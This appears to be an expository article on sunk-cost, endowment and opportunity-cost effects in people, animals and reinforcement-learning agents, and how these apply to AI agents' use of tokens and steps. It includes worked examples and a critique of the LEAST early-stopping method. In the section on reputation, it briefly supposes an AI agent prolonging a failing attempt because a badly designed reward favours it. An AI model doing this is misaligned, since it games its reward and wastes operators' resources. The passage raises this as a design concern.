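# Sunk-cost and endowment effects in how AI agents allocate compute and attention

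## Sunk costs, endowments and opportunity costs, and the rule an unbiased agent follows

A sunk cost is money, time or effort already spent that no later choice can recover, such as the price of a non-refundable ticket or the hours spent on a draft that nobody will use. In standard economic theory, sunk costs should not affect a decision about what to do next, because they are the same under every available option. People often count them anyway, which psychologists call the sunk-cost effect. Having spent more on something makes a person more likely to continue with it, even when the future costs and prospects of every option are unchanged.

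The endowment effect is a similar bias, in which people value a thing more because they hold it. Economists measure it as the gap between the lowest price at which a holder would sell (willingness to accept) and the highest price at which a non-holder would buy (willingness to pay). Either effect can distort how people judge opportunity cost, which is the value of the best alternative use they give up when they spend a resource. People can also misjudge opportunity cost without any past investment or possession, by never considering what else the resource could do. This is called opportunity-cost neglect.

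An AI agent is a program that picks its actions step by step, so it must decide many times within one task how to use its budget. In the most common kind today, a large language model (a neural network trained to predict text) reads the record of the work so far, chooses an action such as searching the web or running code, reads the result, and repeats. A reinforcement-learning agent learns by trial and error which actions bring reward. A language-model agent's budget is the amount it may use of tokens (the word fragments it reads and writes, which providers bill for), tool calls and clock time. The agent also divides its attention, which here means how it distributes its steps among leads, documents and subtasks, not the attention layers inside a transformer, the usual design of a language model. A coding agent that uses its fortieth step on a hard bug cannot use that step on anything else.

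An agent would make a sunk-cost error if it kept searching a poor path because it had already used many tokens on it. It would make an endowment error if it required more evidence to drop its own draft answer than to reject the same answer from someone else. Recognising either error requires a standard for what the agent should have done.

### The forward-looking rule

Economists call the standard deciding on the margin. Heath (1995) puts it plainly: weigh the future costs against the future benefits, and take the action whose benefits exceed its costs by the most. For an agent that may or may not solve its task, the net value of an option is

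chance of success × value of a solution − future cost,

where the cost of a resource is what it would earn in its best other use.

Suppose a solution is worth 100 units and tokens cost 1 unit per thousand. The agent has spent 30,000 tokens on an approach that is going badly. Finishing it would take another 20,000, with a 0.3 chance of success. A fresh approach would take 25,000, with a 0.6 chance.

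| Option | Future cost | Chance of success | Expected gain | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continue | 20 | 0.3 | 30 | 10 |
| Start afresh | 25 | 0.6 | 60 | 35 |
| Stop | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The unbiased agent switches, even though the fresh approach needs more units from here on and continuing is worth something. Subtracting the 30 units already used from every row would change the net values to −20, 5 and −30 but leave their order the same. The error comes from subtracting them from only one row, as people do when they say switching would "waste" the earlier work.

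The argument depends heavily on the price of 1 unit per thousand tokens. When the budget is fixed, the right price is the shadow price, which is the value another thousand tokens would produce in their best use. If another task in the queue could turn a thousand tokens into 2 units of value, continuing is worth 30 − 40 = −10 and the fresh approach is worth 60 − 50 = 10. If the price is above 2.4 units per thousand, the agent should drop this task altogether. An agent that ignores sunk costs completely can therefore still misallocate its tokens if it uses the wrong price.

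The example also assumes that the budget has room for only one more attempt. With 45,000 tokens left, the agent could try both approaches and would only have to choose which to try first. Starting afresh and falling back on the old path is worth 35 + 0.4 × 10 = 39. Finishing the old path and then starting afresh is worth 10 + 0.7 × 35 = 34.5. (Both sums assume that the two attempts are independent and that the old path can still be resumed later.) Starting afresh is still the better first choice, but an agent that finishes the old path first now loses 4.5 units instead of 25. The harm from a reluctance to switch therefore depends a good deal on whether the agent can still try the other approach afterwards.

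### A penalty for quitting

In *Stochastic Model for Sunk Cost Bias*, Kleinberg, Oren and colleagues (2021) represent the bias with a single parameter, λ. Their agent moves through a network of states towards a goal with reward R. At each state it can stop, or pay that state's cost and move to a next state determined by chance. An unbiased agent continues whenever the expected payoff of going on, costs included, is above zero. A biased agent that has already spent K acts as if stopping carried a charge of λK, so it continues whenever the expected payoff of going on is at least −λK. At λ = 0 the bias disappears, and Kleinberg and colleagues regard values between 0 and 1 as the natural range.

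Stopping has a value of zero in this model. A working agent can usually switch to another approach, so the obvious extension is to apply the same penalty of λ per unit sunk when it switches. In the example above, the agent has sunk 30 units, so it values switching at 35 − 30λ and staying at 10. It stays only if λ exceeds 25/30, or about 0.83, which is a strong bias. An agent with λ = 0.5 values switching at 20 and still switches, so an observer who saw only this choice would mistake a moderately biased agent for an unbiased one.

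How much an agent loses to the bias depends on whether it plans for it. Kleinberg and colleagues call an agent naive if it plans as though it will behave without bias from the next step on, and sophisticated if it foresees its own biased choices. Their example is a slot machine that pays $10 with probability 1/3. The casino charges $3 for the first round and $4 for a second. On average, the player gains a third of a dollar on the first round (10/3 − 3) and loses two thirds of a dollar on the second, so an unbiased player plays only once.

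A naive player with a λ of 1/3 who loses the first round has sunk $3, so quitting feels like a loss of $1. That is worse than the expected loss of 67 cents from playing on, so the player plays again, and the expected payoff over the whole game is −1/9 of a dollar. A sophisticated player with the same λ knows that a first round will lead to a second and refuses to start. This player earns nothing, forgoing the third of a dollar that an unbiased player would have made.

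The difference grows on larger problems, where the naive agent's expected loss can rise exponentially with the number of states. In the construction that shows this, the agent first spends an amount R, then enters a path with no reward at the end, where each step requires spending λ times the total spent so far. Each step looks no worse to the agent than the penalty for quitting, so it takes the step, planning to quit after it, and its total spending grows by a factor of 1 + λ. The expected payoff is −¼R(1 + λ)ⁿ⁻², where n grows with the length of the path. With λ = 0.5 and n = 12, the expected loss is more than 14 times R.

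A sophisticated agent never has a negative expected payoff at the outset, because it can decline to begin. It loses by declining too often. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that its payoff falls short of the unbiased agent's by at most λ/(1 + λ) × R. The bound drops to λR/e, or about 0.37λR, for what they call fan graphs, where each step has a cost and may finish the job. Repeated attempts at one task look much like a fan graph. With R at 100 and λ at 0.83, the general bound is about 45 units and the bound for fan graphs is about 31. The sophisticated agent's choice at any state depends on how much it spent getting there, which differs from path to path, and finding its best plan is at least as hard as counting the solutions of a knapsack problem.

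These results depend on the details of the model. A later paper, *Sequential Selling with Sunk Cost Bias* (Kawase and Nakayoshi, 2026), studies an agent that receives one offer a day for a good and pays a holding cost each day it waits. How much the agent loses from its bias depends on how biased it expects to be in the future. An agent that ignores its future bias (the paper calls it optimistic; Kleinberg and colleagues would call it naive) waits too long, and its worst-case loss grows with the square of the time horizon. A sophisticated agent's worst-case loss grows only in proportion to the horizon. An agent that expects its present degree of bias to persist unchanged does exactly as well as an unbiased one.

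### Experiments on people

λ is an assumption of the model. The first evidence that people have anything like a positive λ came from two bodies of work that tested different things.

Staw (1976), in *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy*, had 240 business students play an executive at a struggling company. Either the student or somebody else first chose one of two divisions to receive $10 million of research money. The student then saw five years of results, which Staw made good or bad for the chosen division, and split a further $20 million between the divisions in any proportion. Students who had made the first choice themselves gave that division 64.8 percent of the new money after bad results and 46.0 percent after good ones, according to Armstrong, Coviello and Safranek (1993) in *Escalation Bias*. Putting further resources into a failing course of action, especially one the decision-maker chose,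 became known as escalation of commitment. Staw (1981), in *The Escalation of Commitment To a Course of Action*, later described how it could reinforce itself, since a person who has suffered a setback can often hope to recover the loss by committing more to the same course.

Staw's experiment does not quite demonstrate the sunk-cost effect, because the company had spent $10 million in every condition. The conditions differed in who had made the earlier choice and how it had turned out. Armstrong and colleagues also point out that the students lacked the information to work out which division would earn more on the next dollar, so one could defend favoring either division. The experiment therefore shows that responsibility and bad news change what people do, but not whether they change it for the worse.

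The result has also been hard to replicate. Armstrong and colleagues used Staw's original materials but changed the decision from research to advertising and product design. They ran seven comparisons with 365 subjects, all of whom had made the first decision themselves. On average, subjects gave the original choice 54.1 percent of the new money after bad results and about 55 percent after good ones. In five of the comparisons, they gave it less after bad results than after good ones, and in the other two the difference was not statistically significant. Armstrong and colleagues also cite an earlier replication by Singer and Singer, which kept the research setting and found 46 percent where Staw had found 64.8 percent.

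Białek, Węgrzyn and Meyers (*Economics and Business Review*, 2021) returned to Staw's original wording with a sample of 365 Polish speakers. Their participants put more money into the division that was doing better, regardless of who had made the first choice. Unlike Staw, they did not ask participants to justify the first decision in writing, and that step may contribute to escalation. FORRT's *Knee-deep in the big muddy*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, lists this failure along with one mixed result from 2022. The preregistered *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025) reports partial support. Escalation in Staw's scenario probably exists under some conditions, but reading the vignette is not enough to reliably produce it. This matters because researchers can give the same vignette to a language model.

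The amount spent is the main subject of Arkes and Blumer (1985), in *The Psychology of Sunk Cost*. In their best-known question a student has paid $100 for a ski trip to Michigan and $50 for one to Wisconsin, finds that they fall on the same weekend, and expects to enjoy Wisconsin more. Neither ticket can go back. Of 61 students, 33 chose Michigan. The authors count this among their purest cases, but one of their own later experiments weakens it. They told other students that they had won a free trip to either place, worth $100 or $50, and that they would probably prefer Wisconsin. Nobody had paid anything, and 44 of 86 still chose Michigan. If just over half choose the dearer trip with or without a sunk cost, then some of them may simply be taking the price as a sign of quality. (Training in economics made no visible difference either. When the authors put the paid version to three groups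 with different amounts of it, about a third of each chose Michigan.)

Their strongest design used real money. The first 60 people to buy season tickets at the Ohio University theatre were randomly assigned to pay the normal price of $15 or to receive a $2 or $7 discount. The researchers excluded six people who had come as couples and counted the ticket stubs of the other 54. Over the first five plays, the full-price group used an average of 4.11 tickets each, compared with 3.32 in the $2 discount group and 3.29 in the $7 group. Because everyone held the same tickets and chance decided who paid what, this is very close to an ideal test. But the result is weaker than its fame suggests. The differences were significant only in one-tailed tests and disappeared over the last five plays. The $7 discount also had no more effect than the $2 one, although an effect proportional to past spending should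 have been larger for the larger discount.

The largest effect came from a scenario about an aircraft. A company has put $10 million into a plane invisible to radar, and the work is 90 percent complete when a competitor brings out a better one. Asked whether the company should spend the last 10 percent, 41 of 48 students said yes. When the company had not yet begun and the question was whether to put its last $1 million into such a plane, only 10 of 60 said yes. But the versions differ in more than the sunk cost, because $1 million finishes a $10 million plane in the first and buys a $1 million plane in the second. Arkes and Blumer therefore ran the second version again with $10 million to spend, and again 10 of 60 said yes. This made the planes comparable, but the remaining cost was now ten times higher in the second version than in the first. Also, in every version, only the company with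 the sunk cost has a nearly finished project, and people may care about finishing for its own sake. Conlon and Garland made this objection in the 1990s, and it applies to a good part of the literature.

Arkes and Blumer also asked students to estimate the plane's chance of financial success. The average estimate was 41.0 percent among those with the sunk cost and 34.0 percent among those without. Sunk costs may therefore affect decisions partly by making people more optimistic about the project, though Arkes and Blumer could not tell whether the higher estimates led to the decision or followed from it.

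Their preferred explanation was that people do not want to look wasteful. They also took from Thaler an account based on prospect theory, Kahneman and Tversky's description of how people weigh gains and losses, in which each further dollar of loss hurts a little less than the one before. Suppose someone with a free ticket to a football game is indifferent about going, because the pleasure of the game exactly balances the misery of sitting through a snowstorm. If the same person had paid $12 for the ticket, the misery of the storm would add to an existing loss and so weigh less than it would alone, and the person would go. This account involves no charge for quitting, which is a reason to treat λ as a summary of behaviour and not as a mechanism.

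The evidence for a sunk-cost effect is less settled for effort than for money. This matters for AI agents because their tokens are arguably closer to effort than to a ticket price. *Throwing good effort after bad* (Bogdanov, Devine and colleagues, 2026) reports that Cunha and Caldieraro found people stuck more often with a product when choosing it had taken more mental work, but that Otto failed to reproduce the finding in a series of direct replications. Bogdanov and colleagues suspected that the earlier studies had used the wrong kind of choice, since people only picked between two finished options. They instead had people decide whether to continue a project that would give no reward unless they did.

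In the new task, each "project" had a stated chance of success of 40, 50 or 60 percent and required solving an easier or harder arithmetic problem. Some projects ended there. Others required a second problem, with the difficulty and odds stated again, and paid nothing to anyone who stopped. People accepted the second problem far more readily than an otherwise similar problem at the start of a project. When the first problem was the easier kind, the odds of accepting were about 4.5 times higher in the laboratory (36 participants) and about 8 times higher online (89 participants). The effect is large, but sunk effort is not the only possible explanation. People at the second stage had spent more time as well as more effort, as the authors acknowledge. They had also all accepted the project once already, whereas the comparison group included people who went on to decline.

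The comparison between harder and easier first problems avoids most of this, and it shows a smaller effect. A harder first problem made no difference to acceptance when averaged over all second problems, and raised it only when the second problem was also hard. Bogdanov and colleagues interpret this as a sunk cost of effort, but note that practice or confidence could also contribute.

The founding evidence for the endowment effect is a set of coffee-mug markets that Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler ran and published in 1990 as *Experimental Tests of the Endowment Effect and the Coase Theorem*. Participants first traded tokens that had a fixed cash value for each of them, and the trades matched what theory predicts. The researchers then gave mugs to half of a class of Cornell students and let them trade with the other half. Because chance decided who got a mug, about 11 of the 22 mugs should have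 changed hands. Each of the four rounds produced between one and four trades. The median owner would not sell for less than $5.25, and the median buyer would not pay more than about $2.25 to $2.75.

Such a gap might only mean that buyers dislike spending money. A later experiment at Simon Fraser University tested this by adding a group of choosers, who owned no mug and could take either a mug or a sum of money. Choosers and sellers faced the same outcomes, a mug or cash. The median seller valued the mug at $7.12, the median chooser at $3.12 and the median buyer at $2.87. Almost all of the gap is therefore between people who owned the mug and people who did not.

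### When the past rightly counts

An agent that continues a task after using a lot of resources on it may still be following the rule, because the work already done can change the factors the rule considers.

The most direct effect of the tokens already used is the work they produced. In the worked example, the agent needs only 20,000 more tokens because the first 30,000 completed part of the task, and the net value of continuing already reflects that smaller number. Treating the 30 units as a further reason to continue would count them twice. Some of the work, such as a map of the code or a list of failed fixes, may also be useful in the fresh approach, in which case it favors neither option.

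Past effort also carries information, which can favor either continuing or stopping. Kleinberg and colleagues note that in a project of unknown length, the time already put in can hint at when it will end. For example, a long wait for a bus can make it more likely that the bus will come soon, or suggest that it is not running. Suppose an agent is looking for a file that has a 1/2 chance of existing and, if it exists, is equally likely to be in any of ten folders. The first folder has a 1/20 chance of containing it. After six empty folders, the chance that the file exists has dropped to 2/7, but the chance that it is in the next folder has risen to 1/14. The agent now has more reason than at the start to doubt that the search will succeed, but also more reason to open one more folder, so opening the seventh would not be a sunk-cost error.

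Past spending is also evidence of a path's value, though a weaker kind. *Proxy measures, sunk costs, and Chesterton's fence*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that previous costs are a proxy for previous estimates of value, which may have rested on evidence or thought that the decision-maker no longer has. This argument has some force when an agent has lost the early part of its record and knows only that it once judged the path worth 30,000 tokens, but much less when the agent can still read why it chose the path and what has gone wrong since.

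Reputation is the other common defence. Armstrong and colleagues observe that a manager whose career depends on avoiding bad marks may benefit personally from supporting a project that the firm should drop. The penalty for being seen to quit would come in the future, so an agent following the rule counts it. Reputation can also be a reason to stop. Econlib gives the case of a writer who has put hours into a post, now thinks it banal, and would lose readers by publishing it. An AI agent could face something similar if its operators, or the scoring in its training, treat an abandoned attempt as worse than a long failed one. Continuing would then benefit the agent but waste the operator's tokens, because the reward is badly designed.

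### What a clean test holds fixed

Persistence alone is therefore poor evidence of sunk-cost bias. In the worked example, an agent also stays on the old path if it puts that path's chance of success above 0.55, the break-even point (55 − 20 = 35), when the true chance is 0.3. It also stays if it never considers the fresh approach, or if its instructions give it no way to stop. Each of these agents leaves the same record of actions as one with a λ of 0.9.

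Varying the amount spent distinguishes a sunk-cost bias from mere optimism or the lack of a way to quit. If D is the advantage of switching, which is 25 in the example, and K is the amount already sunk, in thousands of tokens, an agent with a sunk-cost bias stays when λK is greater than D. With λ at 0.5, the threshold is 50,000 tokens, so the agent switches after 30,000 and stays after 60,000. An agent that is merely optimistic, or that has no way to quit, behaves the same at both amounts. A clean test therefore assigns K at random, keeps each option's remaining cost and chance of success the same across conditions, and gives the agent a real alternative. A small D also helps, because a moderate bias may not change the agent's choice when the advantage of switching is large.

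It is hard to vary the amount already spent, K, without also changing the prospects. A description of past spending usually implies other facts, such as that the project is nearly complete, or that it has failed repeatedly, which a reasonable agent would learn from. Stating the remaining cost and the odds of success removes most of this problem if the agent believes the statement, and asking the agent for its own estimate of the odds is one way to check. If its estimates rise with K even though K carries no information, that is still a sunk-cost effect, acting through the agent's beliefs. If they are too high at every K, the agent is optimistic.

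A test for an endowment effect needs the same controls, applied to possession instead of spending. The experimenter randomly assigns who holds the item, offers holders and choosers the same pair of outcomes, and makes sure that holders have not learned anything about the item's value by having it.

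## What the value function of a reinforcement-learning agent counts

Many reinforcement-learning agents choose their actions by a number that leaves the past out by definition. Reinforcement learning treats a task as a series of steps. At each step the agent is in a state s, takes an action a, receives a reward and moves to a new state. Its policy is its rule for choosing actions. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less: with γ at 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37 percent of its size. The value function Q(s, a) is the total discounted reward the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and follows its policy from then on:

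Q(s, a) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

Here E stands for the expected value, and r₀ is the reward for the action the agent is about to take.

### Why past rewards drop out

The value function sums rewards from the present step onward. If the agent has already earned or lost an amount P, its total for the whole task, measured from now, is P + Q(s, a). P is the same for every action, so the action with the highest Q also gives the highest total.

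In the earlier example, an agent is 20,000 tokens away from finishing a poor approach. Without discounting, Q is 10 for continuing, 35 for starting afresh and 0 for stopping. None of these values includes the 30 units it has already spent. An agent that had spent 60 units to reach the same state would have the same three values, so it would also start afresh.

This argument holds only if the agent's value estimates are accurate and its state includes everything from the past that affects the future. If both conditions are met, an agent that always takes the highest-valued action cannot make a sunk-cost error, however much it has spent.

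### How the past gets back in

Agents often see only part of the state, so designers give them a recurrent network, which carries information from one step to the next. *ForageWorld* is a simulated environment in which an agent has to find and revisit patches of resources. *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis* (2025) reports that agents did significantly worse there when a feedforward network, which has no memory, replaced a recurrent one of 512 units. A network that can store where the resources were can also store how long the agent has been walking. Accurate values would not depend on that time unless it had a bearing on future reward, but nothing in the network's design guarantees that the learned values will be accurate in this way.

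A remaining budget or time limit belongs in the state because it restricts what the agent can still do. It is easy to confuse with past spending because, under a fixed total, each token spent leaves one fewer. Suppose the agent in the example started with 70,000 tokens. If it has spent 30,000 and is 20,000 away from finishing, it has 40,000 left, which is enough for the fresh approach that needs 25,000, and it switches. If it has spent 48,000 and is still 20,000 away, it has only 22,000 left and should finish what it started. Both choices are correct, even though the agent persists in the case where it has spent more. If the designer leaves the limit out of the state, the agent cannot distinguish these situations and has to use the same values for both.

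The reward itself can also depend on history. Designers often add extra rewards to guide learning, a practice called reward shaping. Suppose a designer discourages agents from giving up by subtracting λ for every unit already spent when they abandon a path. Kleinberg and colleagues use the same penalty to model the bias, but here it is part of the agent's actual reward. With λ at 0.9, switching is worth 35 − 18 = 17 after 20 units and 35 − 27 = 8 after 30. Continuing is worth 10, so the agent switches in the first case and stays in the second. It shows a sunk-cost effect even though its values are perfectly accurate, because the designer put the effect into the reward. A bonus for progress need not cause this. If the designer subtracts the accumulated bonus however the task ends, every option loses the same amount, but subtracting it only when the agent quits favors continuing.

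A deep reinforcement-learning agent has only a neural network's estimate of Q, learned from a sample of experience. A constant overestimate of the current path's value is only optimism, but an overestimate that grows with the resources already used would produce a sunk-cost effect. This could happen if most long runs in the training data succeeded, so that the network learned to associate long runs with good outcomes.

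### Actions the agent does not have

An agent uses Q to compare only the actions available to it. In many benchmark tasks these are movements, such as velocities for a point in a maze, and the agent cannot choose to end the attempt. Suppose an agent in a dead end has two possible moves, worth 0.2 and 0.1, while a new attempt would be worth 5. The agent makes the 0.2 move because the comparison doesn't include a new attempt, but to an observer it seems to be refusing to give up.

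Adding a quit action solves the problem only if the value of quitting reflects what the agent could do with the time it saves. If quitting ends the task with a reward of zero, the agent will stay for any positive reward, however small, even when another task would yield far more.

### Learning to stop

*The Courage to Stop* (Liu, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) describes this missing choice as a sunk-cost fallacy. The paper studies off-policy methods, in which an agent stores its experience in a replay buffer and trains on samples from it. One network, the critic, estimates Q, and another, the actor, chooses actions. Training consists of episodes, each an attempt from a starting state, and the usual training loop runs an episode to its end even when it is going badly. This wastes steps and fills the buffer with experience from which the agent learns little. The paper's remedy, LEAST ("learn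 to stop"), ends some episodes early.

LEAST keeps a table of the critic's estimates from recent episodes, with one column for each step. At step i of a new episode, it compares the current estimate with the median of column i. If the estimate is lower, LEAST stops the episode and the agent returns to the start. Each step has its own threshold because the remaining reward changes over an episode. Liu and colleagues use the median because a few extreme estimates can distort an average.

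A low estimate may also mean that the agent has reached somewhere new and has more to learn there. LEAST therefore multiplies the threshold by a weight:

ω = median gradient size at this step in recent episodes ÷ current gradient size

The gradient indicates how much the critic would change if it learned from the current step, so a large gradient suggests an unfamiliar situation. (The published pseudocode uses the critic's prediction error instead of the gradient.) Suppose the median estimate at step 20 is 40 and the current estimate is 30. If the threshold were the median alone, the episode would stop. But if the current gradient is twice its usual size, ω is 0.5, so the threshold falls to 20 and the episode continues. When the threshold is negative, LEAST divides by ω instead of multiplying, so an unfamiliar situation still makes stopping less likely.

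Stopping does little good if the agent then walks back into the same dead end. When many recent episodes have stopped early, LEAST adds more random noise to the agent's actions. The standard deviation of the noise is

σ = max(σ_max / (1 + exp(−βτ + μ)), σ_min)

where β is how often recent episodes stopped before a set step, and τ and μ are constants. The noise rises towards σ_max as early stops become more common and returns to its normal level, σ_min, as they become rarer. LEAST also adjusts the number of episodes in its table when the estimates become more disordered, and it stays switched off for the first part of training.

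Liu and colleagues first tried LEAST on PointMaze, where a point must get from the bottom left of a maze to the top right past several long dead ends. They trained a standard algorithm, SAC, for a million steps with and without LEAST, repeating each run with five random seeds. They used three versions of the maze, with the same layout but horizons of 10, 18 and 24. At the longer horizons, SAC's score fell to about 60 out of 100 without LEAST but stayed nearly stable with it.

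They then tested LEAST on four tasks from MuJoCo, a physics simulator in which agents learn to move robot bodies. LEAST improved the final performance of all three algorithms they combined it with (TD3, SAC and REDQ). SAC with LEAST roughly matched DroQ, a more recent variant of SAC, and REDQ with LEAST scored highest overall. In tests of different noise settings, average normalised scores with LEAST ranged from 0.66 to 0.71. But scores could vary more from run to run with LEAST, and on one task TD3 with LEAST learned more slowly at first before reaching a higher final score.

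In the DeepMind Control Suite, where the agents had to learn from images, LEAST made the DrQv2 algorithm converge about 30 percent faster on the task Finger Turn Hard. Across four tasks, LEAST outperformed CURL and A-LIX, two methods that improve how the network encodes images, and came close to a third, TACO.

These gains depend on having reasonable estimates before stopping begins. On Ant, a four-legged robot task, the average score was 6,836 when LEAST started after 750,000 steps and 5,492 after 250,000. The average was 4,718 when the initial table held 50 episodes instead of 250. On Quadruped Run, the smaller table reduced the score from 953 to 751.

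### Whether this is a sunk-cost fallacy

The results make a good case for letting agents cut training episodes short, but they do not show that standard deep reinforcement learning suffers from the sunk-cost fallacy. The baseline agent has no stop action, so it must continue whether it has taken five steps or forty-five. Liu and colleagues also never vary how much the agent has spent while keeping its prospects fixed. They write that forced completion "gives the impression" of an agent fixated on past costs, which fairly describes how it looks from outside.

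A stronger objection applies in PointMaze. The state is the point's position in the plane, and the SAC networks that Liu and colleagues describe are fully connected, with no memory. At any given position, the number of steps a trained agent has already taken therefore cannot affect its next move. It chooses with the same probabilities whether it took five steps to get there or forty-five.

Other features of the task could explain why the agent gets stuck. The reward depends on the straight-line distance to the target, so a dead end close to the target may give a high reward. The discount factor is 0.95, which reduces a reward 50 steps away to about 8 percent of its value, so a long detour is worth little. The agent can turn around in the maze, but either the reward or the discounting could stop it from learning to do so.

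The fault in the training loop is better described as opportunity-cost neglect. The loop continues a bad episode because it doesn't compare continuing with using the same steps for a new episode.

### The median and the value of restarting

LEAST adds a comparison, but the median is a questionable measure of what a restart is worth. Suppose an episode lasts L steps and new episodes earn an average of ρ per step. Continuing from step i takes L − i more steps, so if reward is all that matters, the agent should stop when it expects less than ρ(L − i) from the rest of the current episode. The median of column i measures the return still expected at step i of a typical recent episode. An agent that restarts is back at step 0 and has to take i steps to get that far again.

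Suppose a 50-step episode gives a reward of 100 for success at the end and no reward before then. New episodes succeed 60 percent of the time, so their average reward is 1.2 per step. Suppose also that the median estimate is 60 at every step and there is no discounting. Liu and colleagues scale ω by about 0.5 in most of their experiments, so the threshold here would be 30 when the gradient is ordinary.

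| Current step | Expected reward from continuing | Value of the remaining steps in new episodes | Better choice | LEAST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 35 | 54 | Stop | Continues |
| 40 | 25 | 12 | Continue | Stops |

LEAST gets both cases wrong. At step 40 it abandons an attempt that is nearly finished, whereas a sunk-cost bias would make it continue. The median also depends on the agent's recent behavior. If most recent episodes ended in the same dead end, the median is the value of being in that dead end, and LEAST is unlikely to stop there.

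During training, however, an episode is useful for what the agent learns from it as well as for its reward, and the agent may learn very little from a familiar bad path even if finishing it would earn something. After 200,000 steps in the maze, the replay buffer of the agent with LEAST held a much smaller share of samples that had both low value and little left to learn from. The median is therefore defensible as a rough filter for training data. But an agent deciding whether to finish a paid task, or a language-model agent deciding whether to give up on a failing run, would need an estimate of what its remaining steps could earn elsewhere.

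### Waiting for food and videos

A direct test of the sunk-cost effect needs subjects who can quit, and who sometimes have the same prospects after investing different amounts of time or effort. In 2018 Brian Sweis, David Redish and their colleagues at the University of Minnesota reported such experiments on mice, rats and people. According to Smithsonian magazine's *Both Mice and Men Struggle to Abandon Their Best-Laid Plans*, the researchers put 32 mice, and later 10 rats, in a maze called Restaurant Row, with four feeders that each gave a different flavour of pellet. At each feeder, the animal first entered an "offer zone", where the pitch of a tone indicated a wait of up to 30 seconds. It could skip the offer or accept it by moving into a "wait zone", where the countdown began. It could still leave at any time, but then lost the pellet. People did a similar task on a computer for 30 minutes,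 waiting for short videos of kittens, dancing, landscapes or bicycle crashes.

Time in a session was limited, so time spent waiting for one reward could not be used to earn others. If a reward is worth v and each second could earn ρ elsewhere, staying with r seconds left is worth v − ρr more than leaving. An unbiased subject therefore accepts any wait shorter than v/ρ. As the wait goes on, r falls and staying becomes more attractive, so growing commitment during a wait is not a sign of bias.

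The important comparison is between waits with the same time left. In *Sunk cost sensitivity during change-of-mind decisions*, Redish, Abram and colleagues (2022) give the example of a subject with 10 seconds left who has waited either 5 seconds of a 15-second offer or 15 seconds of a 25-second one. In all three species, subjects who had waited longer were more likely to wait out the same remaining time. Time spent deliberating in the offer zone had no such effect, although it used up the session just as quickly.

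Redish and colleagues later found that the effect occurred mainly in bad deals, where the time left was still longer than the subject would usually accept for that reward. The effect disappeared once the remaining wait was short enough to be acceptable on its own. The difference between bad and good deals was significant in five of six data sets. The exception was the data from people tested in person in the original study.

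### The same pattern without a sunk-cost term

The experimenters chose the offers at random, but the subjects chose which ones to accept. Ott, Masset and colleagues (2021), in *Apparent sunk cost effect in rational agents*, argue that this choice alone could produce the pattern. Their model has no term for time already spent. It gives the agent a willingness to wait, W, which varies between offers with a mean of 18 seconds and a standard deviation of 5. The agent accepts an offer if W is greater than the stated wait. W then drifts at random each second, and the agent quits if W falls below the time remaining.

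Even so, the simulated agent was more likely to stay after a longer wait with the same time left, because it had started with a higher W on average. An agent with 10 seconds left after waiting 15 must have accepted a 25-second offer, so its W began above 25. An agent with 10 seconds left after waiting 5 needed a starting W above only 15. With these settings, the average starting W is about 27 seconds in the first case and 20 in the second. Quitting strengthens this selection, because agents whose W drifts down drop out and those with a higher W remain.

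Redish and colleagues dispute this explanation. They simulated a version of the model that accepts every offer, and the apparent sunk-cost effect remained just as strong. They also varied the model's two sources of randomness and found no linear relation between the size of the effect and the amount of selection on the starting W. They attribute the effect instead to a quitting threshold that falls as the agent waits and to the lack of an upper limit on W, which lets W drift further from the threshold over time. When they removed both features, the effect disappeared.

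This reply does not show that the model counts sunk costs. The simulated agent's quitting threshold is the time remaining, so with 10 seconds left the threshold is 10 whether the agent has waited 5 seconds or 15. For a given current W, it makes the same choice in both cases. Accepting every offer also delays some of the selection until after the wait has begun. An agent with a W of 18 that enters a 25-second wait will usually quit almost at once, so the agents still waiting after 15 seconds are again the keener ones.

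Redish and colleagues have a better case when they compare the model with real animals. In data from 208 mice and several groups of rats, the model could match the size of the sunk-cost effect only by getting wrong how strongly the time left affected animals that had just begun to wait. The animals are therefore doing something the model doesn't capture, which may or may not be counting sunk costs.

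Other explanations have similar gaps. Some models assume that an animal grows hungrier as it waits, which makes the food more valuable to it. Continuing to wait would then not be an error, but hunger cannot explain why people wait longer for videos. Attention also seems to matter. *Sensitivity to Sunk Costs Depends on Attention to the Delay* reports an online experiment in which the sunk-cost effect disappeared when people also had to watch for a button changing colour. Redish and colleagues suggest that the countdown may become associated with the reward and increase motivation, which they regard as a form of endowment effect.

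The range of offers also matters. The mouse study *Change-of-mind neuroeconomic decision-making is modulated by LINC00473 in medial prefrontal cortex* found a sunk-cost effect when offers ran from 1 to 30 seconds, but not when they ran from 1 to 15. This does not help to separate the explanations, because shorter offers both give a biased animal fewer bad deals to persist with and produce less selection among the animals that accept.

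Ott and colleagues propose a cleaner experiment. At a random moment during the wait, the experimenter replaces the remaining time with a new random one. Subjects who have waited for different lengths of time then face the same new offer, and their original choice no longer determines how much time is left. In simulations, the apparent effect disappeared under this design. It returned when they gave the agent a real sunk-cost bias by adding one second to W for every second it waited. The design assumes that the new offer erases the subject's earlier valuation.

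It is hard to find published tests of whether time already spent affects a trained reinforcement-learning agent's choice when the future outcomes are the same. The nearest work studies when agents leave a food source as it runs out. *Adaptive patch foraging in deep reinforcement learning agents* (2022), for example, found behaviour close to optimal after allowing for the discount rate, but it did not test for this effect.

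Putting a trained agent in Restaurant Row would not be enough to test for a sunk-cost effect. If its values were accurate, the agent would never quit a wait it had chosen to accept, so there would be no decisions to compare. An experimenter would have to place it in bad deals or change the offers at random. With a recurrent agent, the experimenter could run two copies through waits of different lengths, give both the same new offer, and compare the values they assign to staying and quitting.

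## When reinforcement-learning agents leave a shrinking source of reward

A bird feeding on a bush takes the easiest berries first, so it finds less and less, and after a while it would do better to fly to a fresh bush, even though it eats nothing on the way. Biologists call this kind of problem patch foraging. It directly tests whether an agent accounts for opportunity cost, because every further step in a depleted patch takes time the agent could spend reaching a new one. The agent can also leave at any moment, so a missing quit action cannot explain a long stay.

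### The marginal value theorem

Under the marginal value theorem, which the biologist Eric Charnov published in 1976, an agent should leave a patch when the patch's current rate of reward falls to the average rate for the whole environment, counting the time spent travelling between patches. A step in the patch earns more than the average step until then and less afterwards.

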